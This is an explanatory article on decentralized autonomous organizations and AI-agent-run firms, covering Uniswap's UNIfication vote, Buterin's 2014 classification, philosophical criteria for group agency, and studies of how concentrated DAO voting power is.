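# Decentralized autonomous organizations and automated firms as precedents for AI-run institutions

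## What DAOs and agent-run firms are

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an organization that keeps its treasury and decision rules in programs on a blockchain and whose members usually vote with tokens. An agent-run firm is a business in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and which supplier to pay. The first DAO to attract wide attention was The DAO, a 2016 venture fund that lost about $50 million to a flaw in its code. Agent-run firms with real customers are newer. Since 2025, Andon Labs and other experimenters have put language models in charge of shops, cafés and online businesses. Both kinds of organization are attempts to replace an institution's usual managers, with published rules and votes in a DAO and with a model's judgement in an agent-run firm.

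The term "DAO" does not refer to any one type of arrangement, and commentators disagree about what an organization needs to qualify as one, according to *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024) by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The paper also says that DAOs control billions of dollars of assets.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared ledger of which many computers each keep a copy. The computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on the next batch of transactions, called a "block". Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. Users are identified on the ledger by addresses, and anyone who holds the secret key to an address can transfer the assets in it. Groups that do not want to trust one keyholder use a multisignature wallet, an account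 that executes a transaction only when a set number of designated keys have signed it, such as five of nine.

The ledger on Ethereum and some other blockchains also stores programs. These programs, called smart contracts, run as written when someone calls them, and they can hold and move money. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave an early example in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014). A client pays $500 into a contract for a new website. If the client agrees that the site is finished, the contract releases the money to the builder. If the two disagree, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. The payment is automatic, but the program cannot check whether the website is any good. Facts about the world have to reach a smart contract from outside, and a service that reports such facts, usually prices, is called an oracle.

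A protocol is a set of smart contracts that offers a service such as lending or currency exchange. Tokens are entries in a smart contract that is in effect a table of addresses and balances. A governance token is a tradable token that gives its holder votes in a DAO.

### The life of a proposal

Uniswap is a protocol for trading tokens, and its DAO votes with a token called UNI. Traders had paid over $1 billion in fees in 2025, all of which went to the people who supply the tokens for trading. That November, Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025), in *UNIfication Proposal*, asked the DAO to use part of the fees to "burn" (permanently destroy) UNI, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. In one older version of the exchange, the suppliers' share would fall from 0.30% of each trade to 0.25%, and the protocol would take the other 0.05%. Hayden Adams founded Uniswap, and the proposal came jointly from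 Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the software, and the Uniswap Foundation, which paid out grants and supported governance.

Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, a proposal starts on the forum and stays there for at least seven days. Members used the UNIfication thread much as shareholders might use a meeting. One asked whether the linked code was the version that would go live, and whether more audits were coming. Another worried that Labs is venture-funded and its investors expect a return. A third complained that the post read more like an announcement than an invitation to talk. If the week ends without clear support, the proposal should go no further, but this is a norm that no program enforces.

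The next step is a five-day poll on Snapshot, a voting website. The poll is "off-chain", meaning its result does not bind any smart contract. Voters must cast at least 10 million UNI in favour.

Token holders take part by assigning their votes to an address, either their own or someone else's. A delegate is an address that votes with power assigned by other holders. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a wallet that delegates must typically give all its voting power to one other wallet. Some delegates treat the role as a job and publish their reasons. One of them, Kpk, explained in *Kpk Delegate Platform* that it backed the UNIfication proposal in November because the proposal tied use of the protocol to the token's value.

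The binding stage takes place on the blockchain. Only an address with at least 1 million delegated UNI can submit a proposal, which contains the exact code instructions that will run if the vote passes. Adams, Ng and Walsh listed eight instructions. One burned 100 million UNI from the treasury. Three rearranged control over fees and switched them on, and another set aside 40 million UNI to pay for two years of growth work. The last three recorded the DAO's consent to a services contract with Labs and to indemnities for the two people who had negotiated it. Voters can check the instructions against the written description of the proposal. In the *UNIfication Proposal* thread, L2BEAT's governance team reported that its researchers had validated the instructions against the published specification before it voted in favour. Another reader noticed that the text named a person, Ben Jones, where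 the code named a company, DAO Jones LLC.

Voting opens after a two-day wait and lasts seven days. A quorum is the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. Uniswap sets it at 40 million UNI and counts only votes in favour towards it. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) gave UNIfication's result on 25 December as more than 125 million tokens for and 742 against.

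Then the timelock began, a compulsory delay between the approval of a decision and its execution, which is two days for Uniswap. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a review window in which anyone can inspect the approved action before it takes effect. The paper adds that the window protects nobody unless a person or body can cancel the action. Some DAOs give that power to an emergency council, a small group that can pause or change a protocol without an ordinary vote.

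When the timelock ends, anyone may execute the decision. Execution is automatic only in the sense that no officer has to approve the payment or sign the transfer. Somebody still has to send a transaction, because a smart contract runs only when called.

Code could not enforce a good part of UNIfication. Most of the Foundation's staff were to move to Labs. Labs promised to stop charging fees on its own website and wallet, and to pursue no strategy that conflicted with token holders' interests. These commitments depend on people keeping them and, if they don't, on a court. The DAO of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, calls a request that nobody can enforce on the blockchain a "social proposal", and it ends with the off-chain poll. An "executable" proposal goes on to a seven-day binding vote and a two-day timelock, much as at Uniswap.

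Different people can have the most power at different stages of a DAO's decision-making. A DAO may let anyone join the discussion but almost nobody submit a proposal, or it may vote on everything in quiet times but depend on a handful of keyholders in an emergency. Madhwal and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the whole process is open because one stage is.

### Buterin's classification

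Buterin wrote the 2014 post because several groups were promoting "decentralized autonomous" entities and, by his account, no one knew what the terms meant. He sorted organizations that own property by whether people or automation make the decisions at the centre and whether people or automation do the work at the edges.

| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| People at the centre | Ordinary organizations; "decentralized organizations" | Robots |
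| Automation at the centre | DAOs | AI |

Buterin's formula for a DAO was "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The ideal DAO would exist on the internet on its own and hire people for the tasks it could not perform. In his scheme, an AI would not need to hire people. Buterin imagined a cloud-hosting business that starts on one rented server, spends its profits on more servers and copies its own software onto them. A more advanced version would find new suppliers through a search engine, and an even more advanced one would enter new industries. He thought such agents would be among the hardest things to build because their surroundings would be hostile. For example, a dishonest hosting company could seek out the copies and replace them with ones that cheat.

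Buterin found it hard to distinguish a DAO from what he called a decentralized organization, in which people make the decisions but follow rules in code. He conceded that controlling all the information behind a decision is almost the same as making it. His test was how people regard collusion: members of a decentralized organization are using it as intended when they band together to get the outcome they want, but the same behaviour in a DAO is a fault. Bitcoin mostly passes as a DAO, since the ledger emerges from miners who each follow their own interest. But in 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed about a block and the ledger split. The operators of the big mining pools met in a chat room, agreed which branch to back, and pushed it ahead of the other within six hours. Users accepted this as legitimate. Buterin concluded that Bitcoin was a DAO with an imperfection in its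 autonomy.

By that test Uniswap's DAO is not a DAO, because its designers wanted a large majority of voting tokens to back one outcome. The term's meaning has changed since 2014. Hassan and De Filippi (2021) note in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* that people now apply it to organizations that run as smart contracts on top of a blockchain, and no longer to the blockchain itself. In January 2026 Buterin wrote that "DAO" had come to mean essentially "a treasury controlled by token holder voting" (quoted in Cryptonewz, 2026). He called that design inefficient and vulnerable to capture, and the remedies he suggested include using AI to relieve voters of decision fatigue (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026).

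### How an agent-run firm works

A language model on its own only produces text. A programmer turns it into an AI agent by running it in a loop with tools, a memory and a goal. The software sends the model its goal, a list of the tools it may use and a record of events so far. The model replies with text that may contain a request, for example to email a supplier. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which chooses its next step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent usually also keeps notes to look up later.

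Suppose a café managed by such an agent runs low on milk. The agent reads the sales figures or a message from the person behind the counter. It compares wholesalers in a web browser, emails one of them, pays from the firm's bank account and tells the staff when to expect the delivery. A person then has to carry the crates in. The decision may take minutes. There is no forum, quorum or timelock unless the owner has added a similar check, such as requiring a person to approve payments above a certain sum.

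In an agent-run firm, staff or contractors do the physical work, and their reports are often the agent's only information about the state of the premises. The owner puts up the money, writes the goal, chooses the model, holds the lease and the bank account in a legal name, and can switch the agent off. The ability to switch it off is an example of override power, which is a person's or body's practical ability to stop, reverse or replace what an organization does.

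The café belongs in the "DAOs" cell of Buterin's table. It has automation at the centre and people working at the edges, so it is closer to his 2014 ideal than most organizations that now call themselves DAOs. But it is not decentralized, because one owner holds the accounts and one company usually supplies the model.

### Three senses of autonomy

The word "autonomous" has three senses that are worth separating when comparing DAOs with agent-run firms. In *Decentralized Organizations*, Gandorfer and Micheler (2025) distinguish two of them: independence from the law and from established economic structures, and the self-executing character of smart contracts. They conclude that DAOs have not fully achieved either. Buterin used the word in a third sense in 2014, to describe an entity that makes decisions for itself.

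Autonomy of execution means that a decision, once made, takes effect without further human action, or at least without anyone's further consent. Uniswap's DAO can transfer tokens and change fee settings this way, but it can't transfer staff this way. An agent-run café can send emails and make payments autonomously, within any limits the owner sets, but it needs people for physical tasks such as handling milk.

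Autonomy of decision means that no human judgement goes into the choice itself. A token vote has none, even if its result takes effect automatically, because people make the choice, as they did when they wrote, debated and voted on the UNIfication proposal. Some protocols have a little, because a fixed formula sets an interest rate or triggers a sale. The agent in the café has much more, because nobody specified in advance which wholesaler it should choose.

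Autonomy from owners means that the organization can carry on against the wishes of those who founded or funded it. This differs from independence from the state because, as Gandorfer and Micheler point out, a founding elite could still dominate a regime it set up outside the state. An agent-run firm normally has no autonomy from its owner. DAOs vary in how much they have, and it is often hard to tell from their rules. The UNIfication plan passed by an open vote, but Uniswap's founder and its development company, Labs, had proposed it. One of the two people who negotiated Labs's contract on the DAO's behalf sat on the board of the Foundation, which co-sponsored the plan. One forum commenter thought the protocol would not stay viable if Labs disappeared, because Labs runs so much of the surrounding infrastructure.

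An organization can have any of these without the others. A vending machine carries out sales by itself but isn't autonomous in any other way. Buterin's self-copying hosting business would have all three.

### The kinds of evidence

Philosophers have worked out criteria for when an organization is a group agent, meaning that it has its own goals and its own picture of its situation, and acts on them. The question for DAOs and agent-run firms is whether any of them meets those criteria. Votes and delegations in a DAO are public, so researchers can partly determine who controls it by counting them, although Madhwal and colleagues caution that the records show addresses, and one person may control several. Case reports cover stolen funds, bought votes, market crashes and the failure of algorithmic stablecoins, which are meant to stay at one dollar by automatically issuing and destroying tokens,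 without full outside reserves. These reports can show how the rules worked under pressure and who stepped in, but not how often such things happen, because people write reports on the cases that went wrong. Court rulings bear on who pays when a DAO causes a loss. Evidence on agent-run firms comes mainly from simulations, in which researchers can run the same business many times without real customers, and from field experiments, which involve real customers and money but only a few businesses.

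## Philosophical criteria for an organization to be an agent

People often say that a company wants to enter a market or that a government fears a rival. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are literally true of the organization or are shorthand for facts about its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the literal reading in the 2011 book *Group Agency*. They start from conditions that any agent must meet, whether person, animal, machine or organization, and then look for groups that meet them.

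### List and Pettit's conditions

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, given what it believes.

The book's example is a robot that keeps the cups and bottles on a table upright. Its sensors scan the table and register whether each object is upright or on its side. When they register a fallen bottle, the robot moves over and stands it up. It must also do this with different objects in different places. A sunflower follows the sun, but it responds to only one kind of change, so it is a much weaker candidate for agency.

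List and Pettit also require "a modicum of rationality". In a critical review of the book, Champagne (2014) breaks this down into how well an agent's attitudes match the facts, each other and the agent's actions. For example, the robot should mostly register fallen bottles as fallen, should not register one bottle as both fallen and upright, and should move towards the fallen ones. It can still be an agent if it makes occasional mistakes, such as knocking over a cup.

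The three conditions are easy to meet. List (2019) accepts in *Group Responsibility* that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them. A lending protocol that raises its interest rate when reserves run short does about as much as a thermostat. But if that makes anything an agent, the agent is the program, which does not include the token holders. The harder question is whether the voters and their procedures together form an agent.

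List's main argument that some groups are agents is based on how we explain their behaviour. Economists explain what a firm does by its goals and information, much as they would explain a person's behaviour. List argues that if they cannot explain the firm's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as physicists' need for gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. The argument does not cover crowds of pedestrians or some organized efforts, such as strikes, in which workers achieve something together but the agents are still the individual workers. A group can be an agent even if its members quarrel.

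### Why counting votes is not enough

If an organization is said to believe whatever most of its members believe, its beliefs can contradict each other when the questions are logically connected. The problem first came up in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that each condition for liability holds while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* uses such a case to show that a vote on the conditions and a vote on the verdict can give opposite results.

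Token-weighted voting has the same problem. Suppose three delegates hold 100 votes between them and their DAO is considering a grant.

| Delegate | Votes | "The treasury is sound" | "If it is sound, we should fund the grant" | "Fund the grant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 35 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 25 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | | 75 | 65 | 40 |
| Result | | Passes | Passes | Fails |

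Each delegate is consistent. B thinks the DAO has the money but shouldn't spend it on the grant. C would support the grant if the treasury were sound, but thinks it isn't. The DAO, however, has agreed that its treasury is sound and that it should fund the grant if the treasury is sound, yet has refused to fund it.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. Their theorem applies whenever a group has to judge at least two independent statements and a suitable compound of them, such as an "if… then" statement. No voting rule can then meet all of these conditions:

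- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group opinions.
- It counts all voters alike.
- It settles every statement by the same formula, using only the votes on that statement.

A DAO does not treat voters equally, because it allocates votes by token holdings. The example shows that unequal weights do not by themselves remove the inconsistency. It disappears if one delegate has more than half the votes, but then the DAO's opinions are just that delegate's opinions.

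### Ways out and what they cost

List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reviews the impossibility results and the escape routes from them. The route that best suits an agent is premise-based voting, in which members vote only on the reasons and the decision follows by logic. Here the DAO would fund the grant, because both premises passed. It would be acting on its stated reasons, but against the wishes of delegates holding 60 of the 100 votes. Whoever decides which statements count as premises would gain power over the result, and delegates who care mainly about the outcome would have a motive to misreport their views. If B voted against its own view that the treasury was sound, support for that premise would drop from 75 votes to 40 and the grant would fail.

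The DAO could instead vote only on the grant, and reject it. This is harder to manipulate, and it is close to what DAOs usually do. Uniswap's binding vote, for example, is on a list of code instructions, not the reasons for them. But the DAO then has no collective view of its treasury, so if another proposal next month depends on the same question, nothing commits the DAO to the same answer. This matters for agency because an agent needs to represent its situation as well as make decisions.

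A third option is to revise after feedback. The delegates hold a trial vote on all three statements, someone points out the contradiction, and they vote again on which result to give up. They could fund the grant despite 60 votes against it, deny that the treasury is sound despite 75 votes that it is, or reject the "if… then" statement despite 65 votes for it. List and Pettit think highly of groups that can do this. As Champagne explains their account, a group that finds and reduces its own inconsistencies is reasoning, and not merely rational. But revising takes time, and the result may depend on which question the group reopens first. Someone also has to notice the contradiction, which is less likely if the three statements come up in separate proposals weeks apart.

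The DAO can also avoid contradicting itself by requiring more than two thirds of the votes to accept or reject a statement. In this example, a contradiction would need three incompatible results to each get that much support. At least one delegate would then have to back all three, which no consistent delegate would do. The drawback is that a higher threshold can leave more statements undecided. With the votes in the table, the DAO would hold that its treasury is sound and have no position on anything else.

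A group with consistent views therefore cannot, in general, get its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone. It may even hold a view that no member holds. Suppose three equal voters agree that a grant should go ahead if and only if it meets three conditions, and each voter thinks it fails a different one. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so premise-based voting approves a grant that all three voters oppose. The members' votes and the rule fully determine the result, but an observer who asked each voter only about the grant would predict the wrong decision.

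### Rival accounts

Peter French, who did much to make corporate responsibility a philosophical topic, placed a company's agency in its "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of posts and powers, plus rules for recognizing when a decision is the company's own and fits its policy. When a director signs a contract under those rules, both the director and the company have acted. The account explains why a policy can outlast everyone who wrote it, and why an employee's private deal is not the company's deal. French would judge a DAO by its written procedure and by whether real decisions go through it. DAOs do well on procedure, since the smart contract executes only proposals that have passed. They may do worse on policy, because a system that executes whatever wins the vote need not have any lasting aims. A clear procedure can also produce the contradiction in the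 table, which is why List and Pettit emphasize how a group combines its members' opinions.

Other philosophers look for agency in the members' attitudes to each other. *Group Agency*, a 2024 encyclopedia entry by Shussett, describes two such views. For Raimo Tuomela, members form intentions in the "we-mode", thinking as part of the group, and not just in the "I-mode". For Margaret Gilbert, people become a "plural subject" through a joint commitment, in which each is ready to do their part and all of them know this about one another. Unlike voting rules, these views explain why people doing something together feel entitled to complain when one of them walks away.

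Applying Tuomela's and Gilbert's accounts to a DAO means looking more at its forum than its contracts, to see whether delegates argue about what "we" should do, and whether they accept defeat and help carry out the decision. A trader who buys the token to resell it a few days later has made no joint commitment. A public ledger is of limited help, because votes on it are not common knowledge if few people look them up. Shussett also notes that these conditions are harder for large groups to meet. List and Pettit don't require a shared intention. They say that members of a terrorist cell can each play a part without knowing the plan. Champagne objects that on this view people could belong to a group agent without knowing that it exists, and that such claims would be nearly impossible to falsify.

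Deborah Tollefsen defends an interpretationist account, which builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent is anything whose behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when one treats it as having beliefs and goals. Its attraction is that it applies the same test to people, animals and companies without looking inside them. To apply the test to a DAO, one could assume that it wants to protect the value of its token and believes what its published accounts report, and then try to predict its next 20 votes. These predictions should be more accurate than ones based only on what the largest delegates stand to gain. List regards such predictive success as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent. Champagne objects that ascribing intentions is something the observer does, and can do to anything.

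Sceptics about group agency think there are only individual agents. Anthony Quinton called talk of group attitudes "plainly metaphorical". On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that most workers are. Seumas Miller defines a joint action as one in which each person has the same end and acts in the true belief that together they will achieve it. Pettit (2014) answers three kinds of sceptic in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. Some hold that talk of group agents is metaphorical, some that the agency belongs to particular people, and some that social theory doesn't need group agents.

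The most serious challenge for DAOs is the claim that the agency belongs to particular people. A sceptic would trace each proposal to its author, each vote to its holder and each gain to whoever received it, and the ledger makes this easier than in an ordinary company. If the interests of five large holders explain every result, adding the DAO as a sixth agent explains nothing more. Pettit grants part of this. He uses the phrase "redundant realism" for groups that merely authorize a sub-group, according to Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013). A DAO that approves whatever its founders propose would be such a group. The example of the grant shows that a group's decisions can differ from its members' opinions, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because whether they do differ in a given DAO is an empirical matter.

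Townsend also asks how group agents can begin. They are supposed to arise when a set of people undertakes to reason collectively, but it seems that only an agent could undertake this. DAOs suggest one answer, since their founders write the procedure before the members join.

### Group agents and AI systems

In his 2021 paper, List argues that organizations and AI systems raise the same philosophical questions because both can be agents without being human. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic. A DAO combines the two, since people make the judgements while programs count the votes and move the money.

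List also notes that a group agent is made up of its members, so it cannot do anything unless some of them act. Designers and operators only cause an AI system to exist, and it may then run with little human input. An agent-run café is therefore more likely than a DAO to contain an agent distinct from any human. But that agent may just be the language model. If the model makes every decision, calling the café an agent as well would be redundant in Pettit's sense. The café would have a better claim to being an agent if its decisions came from several models, staff and standing rules, and if it kept its aims when the owner replaced one of the models.

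Animals can be agents without being responsible for what they do. To be responsible, List argues, an agent must also be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have reasonable access to the information it needs for those judgements, and have control over its choice. Well-run companies can meet the first of these three conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments, which let outsiders challenge a decision and get reasons for it. Few DAOs have an obvious equivalent. A language model will readily give moral reasons for a business decision, but the condition also requires that such reasons guide what it does. Either kind of organization may lack control, for example if a founder can reverse its decision or if nobody can change the code.

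List is interested in responsibility because the blame on individuals sometimes seems to fall short of the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List concludes that regulators should allow powerful organizations in high-stakes settings only if they are set up to meet the conditions. For AI systems he would also accept an arrangement that passes full responsibility to a legal representative. He does not conclude that a group must be responsible whenever individual blame falls short, since a hurricane is not responsible for its damage just because nobody else is.

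### A checklist

These accounts yield seven tests for a DAO or an agent-run firm. Applying them to an actual organization requires evidence about how it behaves and who controls it.

1. Does it keep a picture of its situation, use it in decisions, and correct it when it is wrong?
2. Does it have aims that last from one decision to the next and survive a change of members, staff or model?
3. Can it carry out its decisions, and try something else when the first attempt fails?
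4. When two of its decisions conflict, does anyone notice, and does it have a way to repair the conflict?
5. Do its decisions ever differ from what its largest holder, its founder or its model would have chosen alone?
6. Do goals ascribed to the organization predict its behaviour better than its code and the interests of the people in it?
7. Can it judge whether an action is wrong, get the facts it needs to do so, and refrain from the action as a result? This is a test of responsibility, and an organization could fail it and still be an agent.

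## Measurements of who holds voting power in DAOs

Whether a DAO can go against its largest holder's wishes depends first on how many votes that holder has. In most of the DAOs that researchers have measured, a few addresses hold most of the voting power. It is harder to establish how much control this gives them.

### Delegated votes in 54 DAOs

Madhwal and colleagues started with all 7,864 organizations listed on Tally, a website that tracks votes cast on blockchains. More than half had never recorded a proposal, and many others were tests or duplicates. Of the 636 distinct DAOs that remained, only 80 matched a token in the researchers' price database, and further checks left 54. Of these, 52 had data on individual delegates. The figures are a snapshot from 5 October 2026.

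The sample of 54 DAOs favours those with a traded token and standard voting software. It excludes DAOs that vote only off-chain and is less likely to include failed ones. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

The study's main measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists also use for markets. It squares each delegate's share of the delegated votes and adds up the squares:

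HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one delegate has every vote, and 1/n if n delegates have equal shares. The governance Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of delegates who together hold half of the delegated votes. The Effective Quorum Coalition is the smallest number of delegates whose votes add up to the quorum. The members of this coalition need not agree or even know each other.

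Suppose eleven delegates hold 42, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1% of the delegated votes, and the quorum is 40% of those votes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.42² + 0.15² + 0.12² + … + 0.01² | about 0.234 |
| Governance Nakamoto coefficient | 42% is less than half, but 42% + 15% = 57% | 2 |
| Effective Quorum Coalition | 42% is more than 40% | 1 |

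The largest delegate accounts for three quarters of the index. Four delegates with equal shares would give a similar value, 0.25. If the DAO raised its quorum to 60%, the coalition would grow to three delegates and the other two measures would stay the same.

This invented DAO is close to the typical one in the sample. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated votes, the top five 89% and the top ten 98%. The median index was 0.252 and the median Nakamoto coefficient was 2. The largest delegate's share ranged from under 5% in the least concentrated DAO to 100% in the most concentrated.

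The researchers could calculate the quorum coalition for 38 DAOs. In 24 of them (63%), one delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. The proportion was almost the same among DAOs that had completed a vote in the past year (14 of 23). In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than the total delegated vote, so no proposal could meet it unless holders delegated more tokens.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, analyzed five large protocols (Aave, Compound, ENS, Nouns and Uniswap) using their full history up to June 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has nearly everything, was above 0.94 for voting power in all five protocols and reached 0.99 in Compound, ENS and Uniswap. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together held half of the delegated votes, was 1 in ENS,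 13 in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. It is a better guide to who could decide a vote, because thousands of addresses with almost no votes push the Gini coefficient towards 1 regardless of how votes are divided among the largest holders.

In older data, from late 2022 and mid-2023, European Central Bank researchers also found that a handful of actors held much of the power at Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* summarizes their work, which looked at the 100 largest holders and 20 largest voters.

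### How design choices concentrate power

Some of the concentration dates from a DAO's launch, when its creators typically allocate tokens to the treasury, contributors and investors. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examines what happens afterwards. The researchers read the smart contracts of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and recorded their holdings as of 1 September 2025. They argue that registration, staking and delegation, which are meant to improve security or participation, also concentrate votes.

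In 36 of the 48 DAOs, a token carries no vote until its holder registers it. This can keep the DAO's own treasury from voting, but it also excludes most other holders. On average, only 21% of the tokens held outside the treasury were registered. Two DAOs require an identity check, and at one of them, Goldfinch, just 0.43% of tokens were registered.

Many of the unregistered tokens are at exchanges such as Binance, which hold them for customers, or in lending and trading protocols whose contracts have no function for registering them. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and protocols held more tokens than were registered to vote. Binance registered customers' UNI to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake. The paper suggests letting exchanges pass votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can.

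Fifteen DAOs also require voters to stake their tokens, or lock them up for a set time. This is meant to give votes to committed holders and stop people from buying tokens for a single decision and then selling them. None of the DAOs that used staking had suffered that kind of attack. But to get the most votes and the largest share of profits, holders have to lock their tokens for four years at Curve, Angle and Frax, and for one year at Balancer. Many avoid this by using a specialist firm, which locks the tokens, keeps the votes, and gives the holder a tradable substitute that still earns a share of the profits. As a result, a single firm held about half or more of the voting power in each of these four DAOs: Convex held 53% in Curve and 46% in Frax, StakeDAO held 57% in Angle, and Aura held 65% in Balancer.

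The evidence on delegation is weaker. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegated voters had over 5% more voting power than the ten largest direct voters, and in Gitcoin the difference was 19.5%. Delegation made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it. It spread power out in only one, the 0x protocol, where a wallet can split its votes between several delegates.

Messias and Ide partly blame Tally, which lets holders sort delegates by voting power. They argue that delegates at the top of the list attract still more votes. This is plausible, but they cannot tell from their data whether a high rank attracts votes or only results from them. In the networks they mapped, many small holders were attached to a few well-known delegates, as one would expect. One ENS delegate had more than 6,600 supporters. At Uniswap, by contrast, about 92% of delegations were from addresses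 assigning votes to themselves.

### Turnout

Measured turnout in a DAO depends heavily on whether it is calculated as a share of all tokens or only of those registered to vote. The UNIfication proposal drew about 125 million votes in favour, which was 12.5% of the billion UNI in existence but about 65% of the 192 million registered to vote three months earlier.

Madhwal and colleagues measure voter participation in two ways. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals averaged 4.3% of the token supply, and the number of addresses voting averaged 3.2% of registered delegates. The second figure divides past voters by the current number of delegates, some of whom may have joined after those votes or stopped voting long ago.

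Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, found that DAOs had lower participation and more concentrated voting power than traditional firms. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of DAO research, report that average participation in that study was around 6.3% for DAOs and 70–80% for corporations.

Low turnout makes large holders more powerful than their share of delegated votes suggests. In the example above, the largest delegate has 42% of the votes. If only half the remaining votes are cast, that delegate has 42 of every 71 votes cast, or 59%, and wins any simple majority vote. This happens in practice. Half of Compound's delegated votes belonged to 13 delegates in 2025, but an earlier study, cited in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that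 on average as few as three voters cast a majority of the votes on a proposal. Across 342 DAOs, Cong and colleagues found that "blockvoters", each with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal, controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions.

### From concentration to control

These figures show who could decide votes, and there are several reasons to be careful about concluding that the same people control the DAO.

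A person or firm with several addresses makes a DAO look less concentrated than it is. In Compound, for example, two of the delegates with the most supporters belonged to the venture capital firm a16z, and another two to the investment firm Polychain. A multisignature wallet can cause the opposite error, because several people share one address. Outsiders can rarely tell who is behind an address. Messias and Ide could link fewer than 450 of the 86,445 delegates on Tally to a forum user with reasonable confidence.

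Meeting a quorum also doesn't guarantee that a proposal passes. The delegate with 42% can meet the quorum alone, but the other ten can still defeat the proposal if they cast more than 42 of their 58 points against it. That would take a turnout of over 72% among them, which is unusual in most DAOs. So a delegate who can meet the quorum alone will often be able to win alone too, but only because the others don't vote, and they could vote if a proposal alarmed them.

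Large delegates may also disagree with each other or not vote. Balietti and colleagues cite research showing that individuals with enough power to change a result rarely use it. Holders can also take their votes back from a delegate they dislike, though this is less of a safeguard if few of them keep track of what their delegate does.

Evidence that large voters act together is limited. *Voter Coalitions and democracy in Decentralized Finance* (2022) applied a clustering method called k-means to voting records at MakerDAO, the DAO behind the stablecoin DAI, and found three blocs. K-means puts voters with similar records into however many groups the researcher chooses. People who vote alike may have made a deal or may just have similar interests.

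Large shareholders also dominate many companies and form coalitions. Concentrated votes would not make a DAO unusual, although Cong and colleagues find that votes are more concentrated in DAOs than in traditional firms. A more important difference is what the votes decide. Shareholders usually leave the running of a company to managers, while a DAO's voters can directly change its code and spend its treasury. A company also cannot vote the shares it owns in itself. In ENS, however, some treasury tokens were registered to vote, and in five other DAOs, so were some tokens still under a lock-up schedule for staff or investors.

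Measures of voting power can overstate control, but they can also understate it because they omit the power to decide which proposals reach a vote and the emergency powers that some founders and councils hold.

### Votes by insiders

Actual decisions would be better evidence of control. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,124 proposals in 872 DAOs that voted on Snapshot between November 2020 and December 2022. It used public records to identify "contributors", defined as the addresses of a project's owners, administrators or developers.

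In most DAOs, contributors had little voting power. Their median share of the votes cast was 4.26%, even counting people who contributed only to other DAOs. But in 66 DAOs, about one in 13, contributors cast more than half of the votes on average, and in nine they were the only voters.

The researchers then measured how often contributors decided a vote in their own DAO. They counted contributors as deciding a proposal if they cast more votes for the winning option than its other supporters did, and more than the runner-up received. By this test, contributors decided 2,100 proposals (6% of the total) across 178 DAOs (20%).

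The study's test does not always show whether contributors changed the result. Suppose that contributors cast 40 votes for a grant, other supporters cast 35 and opponents cast 25. The study would count this as the contributors' decision, although the grant would have passed 35 to 25 without them. If contributors instead cast 20 votes for the grant, other supporters 30 and opponents 40, the grant would fail without the contributors, but the study would not count it as their decision. The researchers also consider their list of contributors incomplete, because it omits anyone whose address does not appear in the records they used. The 6% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It also comes from off-chain polls, which a DAO's leaders can ignore.

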